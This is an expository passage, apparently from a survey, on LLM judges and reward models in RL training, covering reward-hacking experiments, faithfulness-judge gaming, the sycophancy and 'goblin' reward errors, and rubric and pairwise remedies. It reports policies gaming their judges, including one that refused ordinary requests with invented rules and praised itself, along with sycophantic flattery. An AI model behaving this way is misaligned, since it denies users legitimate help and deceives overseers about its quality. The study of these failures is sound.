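In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 judges. Judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to give only a score, and others with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion learned to reason first. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training small policies built on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 for up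 to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a judge that gave only a score ended up exploiting it. Most eventually got the maximum of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, as in the 2022 experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

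Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving, also according to the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so these judges seemed to solve the problem. But in the outputs the researchers read, the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them and praised its own refusal. Such refusals received high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

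These outputs also received inflated scores from another judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, this policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. The ranking alone would suggest that a model with 8 billion parameters was among the best available at creative writing. The trick was less effective on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. The policies built on the two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard.

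The judge's original prompt called for a very low score if an output was written to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues revised the prompt several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The researchers also varied how they trained the judges. The table sets each judge's agreement with the reference judge beside what happened to the policies:

| Judge | Agreement on a fixed test | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
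|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone, 4 billion | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| The same, 8 billion | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning first copied from the reference judge, 4 billion | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| The same, 8 billion | 89.3 | Keep rising |

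The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results. Agreement on a fixed test was therefore a poor guide to what happened in training. Rubrics raised the agreement of a judge with no special training from 41.7 to 60.9, so they can improve a judge's verdicts without making it safe to optimize against.

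Longer reasoning by the judge also helped, at least by the reference judge's scores. Policies hacked a judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote 200. Policies trained against either judge scored lower on average than those trained against the judge that wrote nearly 1,000. The size of a reasoning judge still mattered, since policies trained against the one with 1.7 billion parameters eventually got worse.

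Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation, which trains a judge to copy the reference judge's reasoning, is essential. A less favorable explanation also fits their results. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may learn its errors too, so an output that the small judge wrongly scores highly also gets a high score from the large one. The reference judge's scores would then keep rising because both judges make the same mistake. The researchers would have reported a success if they had tracked only those scores.

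### Answers trained to look faithful

Some judges score how well documents support an answer without checking whether the answer is correct. They are common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers questions using documents found by a search. A model can get a high score by copying sentences from the documents, even if the sentences don't answer the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG models on word-overlap measures that are quick to compute and approximate what faithfulness judges score. On PubMedQA, a biomedical research question set, accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to an average of 0.21 afterwards, counting only answers the policy itself stated. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A faithfulness judge would still have rated the copied text highly.

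Copying did the most harm when it replaced the answer. If the policy answered first and then copied, the answer was still there, followed by a lot of unnecessary text. Nagori also found that penalizing bad formatting, a common fix, could backfire. The penalty raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for a cleaning step alone. The study trained its policies against a simple stand-in for a judge rather than the judges themselves. A language model that reads the whole answer might be harder to exploit this way.

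The judges' averages were also incomplete. One of them, RAGAS Faithfulness, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. The average alone doesn't show these missing scores. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) proposes comparing individual sentences instead of whole answers, so that training never reinforces copied or empty ones.

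### Two cases from ChatGPT

The effects of small reward errors have also reached ordinary users. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to such an error. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

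The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, this reward gave higher scores to those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs in the Nerdy style, but mentions in other outputs rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI had also reused some model outputs as examples for later training, which probably spread these words further.

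OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding agent, Codex. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to notice, but a habit such as agreeing too readily could spread in the same way and be much harder to find.

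On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

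The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The goblin reward accidentally favored something nobody wanted. Thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, probably did measure what users liked at that moment, but that is a poor guide to whether the advice was good for them.

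### Penalties for drifting too far

The oldest remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting model. Training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{judge}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An output $y$ that has become much more probable than it was under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ needs a higher score to be reinforced. In the first example above, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the share of overrated outputs from 96% to 29%.

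The evidence for this remedy is weak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty gave no measurable improvement in real quality at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score, and the policy exploited the judge at all four.

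The penalty also discourages good changes, because it applies whether an output has become more probable for a good or a bad reason. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments on short fiction, adding a KL penalty to their method reduced its win rate against the untrained model from 73.9% to 50.5%, which removed nearly all of the improvement.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a 2024 theoretical result that a KL penalty doesn't prevent hacking if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. Suppose the starting model writes a particular piece of nonsense one time in a billion, and the judge overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same change could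 add at most 0.09 points. A bounded scale therefore prevents this kind of failure, but Liu and colleagues' judges used one and policies still exploited them.

### Several judges at once

An ensemble makes hacking harder because an output has to fool several judges. The earlier experiments with reward models showed that the benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how uncertainty shared by judges can lead the trained model to refuse, even when a jury of judges supplies the reward.

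Liu and colleagues' results suggest that an ensemble of judges may also be fooled, although they didn't test one. They trained a policy against a small Qwen judge, and the policy's outputs then fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 too. Adding those two models to the reward would probably not have prevented this. Both come from OpenAI, so a more varied panel might have done better.

### Win rates within a group

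Pointwise scores stop being useful when every rollout gets the maximum, but a pairwise judge still has to pick a winner. If each rollout's reward is the share of the others that it beats, the standard rises as the policy improves. Suppose a story with a sad ending always beats one without. The first rollout with a sad ending gets the full reward, but once every rollout has one, the ending no longer gives any of them an advantage. By then the policy writes only sad endings, and the reward does nothing to bring back other endings.

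The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise judging protects against exploitation. When Motwani and colleagues trained with all their criteria for fiction at once, the win rate against the untrained model was 69.6% with pairwise rewards and 57.5% with pointwise ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, the policy exploited a pairwise judge without reasoning, even though that judge matched the reference judge's choice on 90.0% of test pairs. A reasoning judge matched 94.8%, and the policy trained against it also manipulated its judges. That policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, compared with 39.1% on the hard prompts for the policy trained with pointwise scores. Pairwise judging may have given it another way to manipulate the judges, since a policy can also win by making the other answer look worse.

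Comparing every pair in a large group takes a lot of compute. *ArenaRL* (2026) tests five tournament formats and uses the full set of comparisons as the standard for judging those that need fewer. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) also compares its tournament rewards for long-form writing with a baseline of full pairwise win rates. *Writing-Zero*, a 2025 method for creative writing, chooses one rollout at random and compares each of the others with it. Eight rollouts then need 7 comparisons instead of 28, but each comparison gives only a win or a loss, so the reward is much coarser. *Writing-Zero* reports more resistance to reward hacking than with scalar rewards.

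### Ranked reference answers

The average win rate within a group never changes, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament Style RL* (2026) compares each rollout with a fixed set of reference answers instead. The researchers collect answers of varying quality before training and rank them. A rollout's score is the share of these answers that it beats.

A rollout that beats three of five reference answers scores 0.6, and one wrong verdict changes that score by 0.2. With 20 reference answers, a wrong verdict changes the score by only 0.05, so occasional errors matter less. Each rollout needs the same number of comparisons, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. The researchers report better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blindly also preferred the new method's.

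Fixed reference answers also stop being useful once the policy beats all of them every time, because every rollout then scores 1 and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. New and better reference answers would fix that. But they wouldn't fix a consistent bias in the judge, because a policy that has learned to exploit the bias can beat any number of answers that don't.

### Retraining or replacing the judge

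A judge becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those the judge was trained on, so developers can label the policy's latest outputs and retrain the judge. The new labels then cover the kinds of outputs that currently expose the judge's mistakes. RL-XAR similarly relearns its rubrics after each round.

The new labels have to come from someone who can recognize the problem. If Liu and colleagues had used gpt-oss-120b to label their policy's responses, it would have scored the refusals highly, and retraining would have trained the small judge to do the same. People would have spotted the refusals easily. Detecting subtler tricks may require experts, or at least raters with time to check facts.

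Replacing the judge sometimes works too. After the accidental case with factual questions, the researchers switched to a simpler judge for training. *When the Judge Gets Played* reports that the formatting trick never appeared again in any later model or data mixture. This doesn't show that simpler judges are safer in general, because a different judge may have different weaknesses that the policy hasn't found yet.

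### Adding criteria one at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method from Motwani and colleagues, changes the goal during training so that the policy has less time to exploit any part of it. It needs neither human labels nor a stronger model. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method depends on that model being better at judging stories than at writing them.

The researchers define this gap as

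$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G} > 0$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average quality of a single story and $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ is the average quality of the story the model picks from $N$ of its own. To measure it, they had models with 4 and 8 billion parameters compare their own stories in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with other stories for the same prompts. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when $N$ was only 2. Their lead grew with $N$ and was larger for the bigger model. GPT-5.2 defines quality in this test, so the measured gap includes any taste that the small models share with it.

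When training used a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This is over-optimization on a small scale, and it is why the method adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. If $k$ criteria are active and $k$ is more than 1, the weights are

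$$w_{\text{newest}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{each earlier}} = \frac{1}{2(k-1)}$$

Each rollout's reward is the weighted average of its win rates on the active criteria. With four active criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. When a fifth arrives, the fourth drops from 1/2 to 1/8. This weighting focuses training on the newest criterion while still lowering the reward if the policy gets worse on the old ones.

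Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If they couldn't choose a tie, any two of them agreed about 80% of the time on average, which is unusually high for fiction and suggests that the improvement was easy to see. When GPT-5.2 judged the stories, training raised the model's win rate against an untrained model twice its size from 12.1% to 40.0%.

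When training used a fixed rubric and pointwise scores, the judge's score rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The outputs became more repetitive, and some stories contained stray words in other languages. Rubric Curriculum RL kept improving past 1,000 steps. It also preserved 93% of the policy's original entropy, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric. Entropy measures how varied the policy's word choices are.

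Further experiments varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on two fiction benchmarks, both judged by GPT-5.2:

| Training | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores, all criteria at once | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Pointwise scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7 | 61.4 |
| Pairwise win rates, all criteria at once | 69.6 | 68.2 |
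| Pairwise win rates, criteria added gradually (full method) | 73.9 | 69.3 |
| Full method without extra weight on the newest criterion | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| Full method with three other orders of criteria | 73.9, 79.6, 81.0 | 51.4, 62.1, 72.1 |

Most of the gain in fiction comes from the pairwise comparisons. Adding the criteria gradually contributes only 4.3 points on the first benchmark and 1.1 on the second. Each FictionBench evaluation covers 40 pairs of stories, so differences of a few points could be chance. The order of the criteria seems to matter more than adding them gradually, but the order that did worst on one benchmark was not clearly bad on the other.

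The schedule helped more on health questions. On the part of HealthBench where several physicians had confirmed each criterion, pointwise training improved the score by 7.5% when it used all the criteria at once and by 23.9% when it added them gradually. Pairwise comparisons increased the improvement only slightly, to 25.4%.

The human evaluation compared the full method only with the untrained model, so it can't show whether readers would notice the benefit of adding criteria gradually. With 13 criteria and 100 steps for each, the last one is added after 1,200 steps. From then on, the policy again trains against a fixed rubric and a fixed judge, and only a longer run could show whether it starts to exploit them.

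## Building one judge for many domains

People bring bug fixes, condolence letters and questions about headaches to the same chatbot, and developers often train on a mixture of such prompts in one run. The simplest setup would be a single judge that scores every rollout, which would also require fewer human labels. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues describe how a reusable judge applies past human judgments to new outputs, so each label is more useful if the judge covers more domains. HealthBench needed 262 physicians, and few fields could assemble such a panel. A general judge could also score requests nobody planned for, such as a tenancy dispute retold as a bedtime story.

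A judge for many domains would need to know what matters in each one and avoid applying one domain's standards to another. Completeness is vital in a medical reply, but a preference for it misled judges on Meta's paper sections.

### How uneven current judges are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. In most domains, the judge has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The "precise instructions" domain covers requests such as answering without the letter u. In the "focus" domain, the wrong responses are a model's answers to slightly altered versions of the prompt, so they read well but miss the request. The "ties" domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and a judge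 loses points if it scores the right answers too far apart.

| Judge | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72 billion) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
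| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Older Skywork (Gemma 2, 27 billion) | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 75.8 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably score higher. Which judge is better depends on the domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Skywork-V2, a far smaller judge, by 12 points in math but trails it by 18 on focus. The average weights all six domains equally, which wouldn't match any real mix of users.

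High scores also cover less than the column names suggest. Each safety item compares one refusal with three responses that comply, so a judge that always prefers refusals would score well, and the column would not detect over-refusal. No column measures taste in fiction. Some focus prompts are requests for a piece of writing, but the judge only has to identify which response does what the user asked.

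### From benchmark scores to trained models

A developer choosing a judge wants to know which one will produce the best policy. Malik and colleagues tested in two ways whether RewardBench 2 scores predict this. In the first test, 113 judges each picked the best of 16 responses from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to each prompt in seven other benchmarks. The judges' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Six of the seven benchmarks have answers that a rule can check, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the scores predict a judge's performance on stories.

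They then trained the same model against 17 of the judges with PPO. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained directly on preference pairs, without a judge, averaged 60.3. Judges with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the model's average to about that level.

The judge's origin did matter. Some of the top-scoring judges started from Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, while the policy was a Tulu model built on the same Llama base. Policies trained against those judges did much worse. Results also dropped when the judge and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good judge's recipe to their own model rather than download the judge. This advice is a problem for anyone hoping to build one judge for everybody. It is also in tension with the usual remedy for self-preference, which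 is to use a judge from a different model family than the policy.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, found that among the best judges of that time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

### Whether more data helps every domain

If judges are uneven only because they have seen too little, more preference data and larger models should eventually fix it. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on replies. The researchers, from Alibaba and Fudan University, trained scalar judges with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and followed their loss on three kinds of test:

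- On adversarial tests, where the worse response contains a planted error or misses the point, every size of judge kept improving with more data.
- On objective tests, which have known answers, the 72-billion-parameter judge improved throughout. The 7-billion one improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
- On subjective tests, with preferences from chatbot users, trained raters or GPT-4, more data didn't help a judge of any size.

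Reply length explains part of the last result. Early in training, the judge was right on 82% of the Stack Exchange pairs in which the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the judge came to rely less on length. Some subjective tests reward length, and a judge that relies less on it scores lower on them. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter judge generally scored higher than the 7-billion one, but more data still brought no improvement. The correction barely affected the test with trained raters, so something other than style must be limiting scores there. The cause may be disagreement between raters, or a difference between what they and Stack Exchange voters want.

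One result favors a general judge. Wang and colleagues trained one judge on 800,000 pairs from all of Stack Exchange and another on pairs from its mathematics board alone. The mathematics judge matched chatbot users' votes 62.9% of the time and the broader one 62.8%, while a judge trained on Reddit votes matched them 55.1% of the time. People seem to reward the same qualities in answers to ordinary questions as in mathematical explanations, perhaps correctness, clarity and relevance.

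Wang and colleagues also used the 72-billion-parameter judge as a starting point for further training on other preference datasets. The table averages their published scores and shows how many percentage points the Stack Exchange stage added:

| Type of test | Gain with 7,000 further pairs | Gain with 800,000 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | 3.4 | −0.4 |
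| Subjective (3) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Safety (4) | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Scores on three of the four safety tests were already above 90%, which left little room for gains. Still, general preference data mostly helped on tasks with right or wrong answers, and even there it helped much less once a developer had plenty of other pairs.

### One model trained on mixed data

The most common way to build a general judge is to pool preference pairs from many domains and train one scalar model on all of them. Malik and colleagues compared two well-known collections and found that the Skywork data helped most with focus and safety, while the Tulu data helped most with factuality. Training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone, for every starting model they tried.

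The data made less difference in math, where judges built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat judges built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are known for being good at math. So a judge seems to get its knowledge largely from its base model, and to learn how to use that knowledge from preference pairs.

Mixed data can also interfere. Without the Stack Exchange stage, the WorldPM experiments give these scores for 72-billion-parameter judges trained on three datasets:

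| Training data | Math (PPE) | Human votes (PPE) | Harmlessness (RMB) | Safety (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.9 | 64.8 | 69.4 | 92.0 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.8 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 93.5 |
| RLHFlow mixture, 800,000 pairs | 79.4 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 92.1 |

The large mixture gave the best judge for math and for human votes, but it lowered the score on one safety test by 9 points and left the other unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter judges showed the same drop. The more likely explanation is that the two tests define "unsafe" differently and the mixture happened to match one of them, since a general loss of ability would probably have lowered both scores. Adding more pairs wouldn't show which definition is right.

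### One judge with criteria for each prompt

A judge can read a domain's standards alongside the prompt instead of storing every domain's standards in its parameters, as DeepSeek-GRM and rubric-based judges do. Checking a response against a written criterion is much the same skill in law as in cooking, so it transfers well between domains. Knowing which criteria to apply transfers less well. GPT-4o, for example, did worse with criteria it had written itself.

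In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues divide criteria into those drawn from the task itself and those drawn from outside knowledge, such as statutes or financial guidelines. The second kind takes less work per prompt, because a developer can reuse a professional standard for every prompt in that profession. For the first kind, someone has to work out each time what a particular user wants from, say, a particular letter.

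The guidance can also come from examples. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives judges written evaluation "skills" and sets aside 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop them. This is far less data than the hundreds of thousands of pairs used to train a scalar judge, and a developer can read and correct the skills.

### Specialists and a router

A third design keeps a separate judge for each domain and adds a router, a small classifier that sends each prompt to the right judge. RewardBench 2 scores give a rough estimate of the possible gain. If a perfect router sent factual questions and ties to LMUnit, math to Gemini 2.5 Pro and everything else to Skywork-V2, the average score would rise from 84.1, for the best single judge, to 88.1. This estimate is optimistic because the specialists were chosen by their scores on the same test.

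Routing errors reduce the gain. Sending a focus prompt to Gemini instead of Skywork-V2 lowers expected accuracy by 18 points. Differences between the judges' scales don't affect GRPO, as long as all the rollouts for a prompt go to the same judge.

A specialist judge can be useless outside its narrow domain. Neither the judge trained on professional writers' edits nor the one trained on Reddit votes did much better than guessing on other tests of writing. A router would therefore need finer categories than "creative writing", to separate "improve this paragraph" from "write me a story". Many prompts also belong to two domains at once.

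### Rules combined with a judge

A program can replace the judge for some prompts. In RewardBench 2, the labels for precise instructions come from small programs that test each constraint, so those programs would match the labels every time. If the router above sent these prompts to the programs, the average would rise from 88.1 to 93.7, a larger gain than the total from routing between judges. In practice, a person or model would first have to write a program from the user's instructions.

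Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its model Kimi K2 describes a combination of this kind. Rules and tests scored tasks such as mathematics and code. For open-ended requests, the model judged pairs of its own outputs against written rubrics. Moonshot kept training this judge on tasks with checkable answers, expecting that better judgment there would improve its verdicts elsewhere. The WorldPM result with the mathematics board makes that more plausible. Moonshot also warned that its rubrics could favor confident answers where doubt was appropriate. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes a similar division. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it used a generative judge with a rubric for each prompt.

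Kimi K2's rules and judge mostly handled different prompts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply both to the same output. Their judge is a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability $D$ that a person wrote the output. It keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to spot the policy's latest habits. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot D$$

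where the first factor is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. Take three fixes for a faulty program. A small fix that passes the tests and looks human, with $D = 0.8$, earns 0.8. A complete rewrite that passes, with $D = 0.1$, earns 0.1. A neat fix that fails the tests earns 0, even with $D = 0.9$.

A weighted sum would require choosing weights, and a bad choice could rank a failing output above a passing one. With 60% of the weight on style, the failing fix would score 0.54 and the passing rewrite 0.46. Multiplying needs no weights, but the second factor has to stay positive. If the second factor were $\log D$, a common choice in similar methods, a correct output with $D = 0.5$ would earn −0.69, less than the 0 for a wrong one.

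Damani and colleagues tried the method on real bug fixes by programmers. It raised a small model's accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its changes about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept changes small but didn't raise accuracy, since the examples show style directly and only imply correctness.

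The method also helped when the check was flawed. On a number puzzle where the policy could exploit the check, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, whereas training on the check alone led to reward hacking. For stories, the check was a language model's choice between the policy's story and a human one. The policy's win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%, and its stories were more varied than those from training on the check alone. The method carries over to new domains, but a judge trained for one domain doesn't carry over to another because each needs its own human examples.

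### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

In August 2025, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed what its researchers called a "universal verifier", in which a language model looks things up to check and grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The report linked the verifier to improvements in GPT-5 in both subjective and checkable areas.

In July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's researchers publicly credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and said they had new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. They didn't describe a judge or give its accuracy in any domain. It is also unclear from their statements whether a "universal" judge would be one model for everything or one recipe for building many judges. The experiments with Tulu suggest that this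 difference matters.

### When two domains claim the same text

Even a judge with perfect scores in every domain would need a rule for combining them. Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a saboteur blows up a guard post, and the policy writes three drafts. One judge scores literary quality and another scores safety, both from 0 to 10:

| Draft | Content | Literary quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
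| A | Gripping, with a working recipe for the explosive | 9 | 4 |
| B | Graphic injuries, no usable technical detail | 7 | 6 |
| C | Cuts away before the blast | 4 | 10 |

Three reasonable rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 70% literary quality and 30% safety | A (7.5), then B (6.7), then C (5.8) |
| Safety of at least 7, then literary quality | C wins; A and B fail |
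| In adult fiction, ignore gore but reject usable instructions, then literary quality | B, then C; A fails |

No choice of weights makes draft B the winner. If $w$ is the weight on literary quality, drafts A, B and C score $4 + 5w$, $6 + w$ and $10 - 6w$. C wins when $w$ is below about 0.55, and A wins above that. A weighted sum can therefore miss a sensible compromise whatever the weights, and a developer who adjusts them to find one will only switch between the extremes.

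The threshold rejects draft B because the safety score combines gore with help building a bomb. The context-dependent rule separates the two, but it relies on context that users can fake, such as a claim to be writing a novel. A false claim matters little if the draft is only gory but a great deal if it contains a bomb recipe, so this rule rejects draft A whatever the user says.

Better measurement could show whether the recipe works, how easily someone could find it elsewhere and how many readers prefer draft A, but not how much duller it is fair to make novels for a small reduction in risk. Readers enjoy the better chapter, while strangers bear the risk. A thriller publisher and a children's homework app could agree on every score in the table and still have good reasons to choose different rules. With a single judge, whoever sets the rule makes that choice for everyone who uses it.

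### A hard case: judging research

If judging is a general skill, strong models should do it well in fields where they can already do much of the work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

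The experts also found the task hard. Before discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs with such a preference and a score difference of at least two points.

On those pairs, other experts matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time. For this estimate, each proposal's score came from a randomly chosen researcher who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, so different people may have scored the two proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

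The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5 may well have some skill, though, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased.

Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. For its overall score to be 60%, it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, where guessing would get about 9. This is probably because models favored the proposal that answered the question most directly, although their rubric told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed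 the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those pairs. RewardBench 2 rewards following the user's request closely, under "focus", but here the same habit made judges less accurate.

The researchers' written rubric helped some models, raising Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Examples of past preferences were less reliable and lowered Claude Opus 5's score. Models often inferred from them which techniques particular researchers liked, which is a poor guide for judging a new proposal.

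Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. But the benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

Research judgment may also involve more than one skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with what research communities went on to publish. The models fell well short of the communities' taste, but came closer in choosing directions than in turning them into concrete approaches.

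Expert preference can also be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites evidence that verdicts on ideas often change once someone carries the ideas out. Its benchmark instead takes points where an agent had to choose a direction and labels the better choice by what happened later. This makes part of research judgment checkable. It works for experiments that finish in hours or days, but much less well for a proposal about risks from systems that don't exist yet.

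### One judge or many

The strongest argument for a general judge is that judging depends mostly on understanding. A judge has to know the subject, grasp the request and notice what is missing, and a better language model does all of these better. Pooling training data raised the average score in Malik and colleagues' tests with every starting model, and training on votes about mathematical explanations helped a judge with ordinary questions. Real requests also span domains. A judge specialized in literature would pass the saboteur's recipe and one specialized in safety would pass a lifeless chapter, so one judge has to read the whole text for both problems.

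The strongest argument for specialist judges is that domains differ in their standards as well as their facts. Reddit readers and professional editors disagree about what good writing is, so a single score must either reflect one group's standard or mix the two. Good labels from the right people can also matter more than model size. A judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, predicted those votes better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Specialists also limit the damage from reward hacking. A weakness in a shared judge can affect everything the policy writes, but a trick that exploits a fiction judge won't raise scores on medical prompts.

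Which side is right depends largely on why a judge fails in a given domain. A larger model and more data should help a judge that lacks knowledge, as they did on WorldPM's objective tests. They won't help a judge that applies the wrong standard, which may explain the flat results on the subjective tests. Giving a general judge the relevant standard with each prompt can fix this if someone has written the standard down, as with safety policies. A forum's sense of humor is mostly recorded in its votes, so a specialist trained on those votes still looks like the better choice there.
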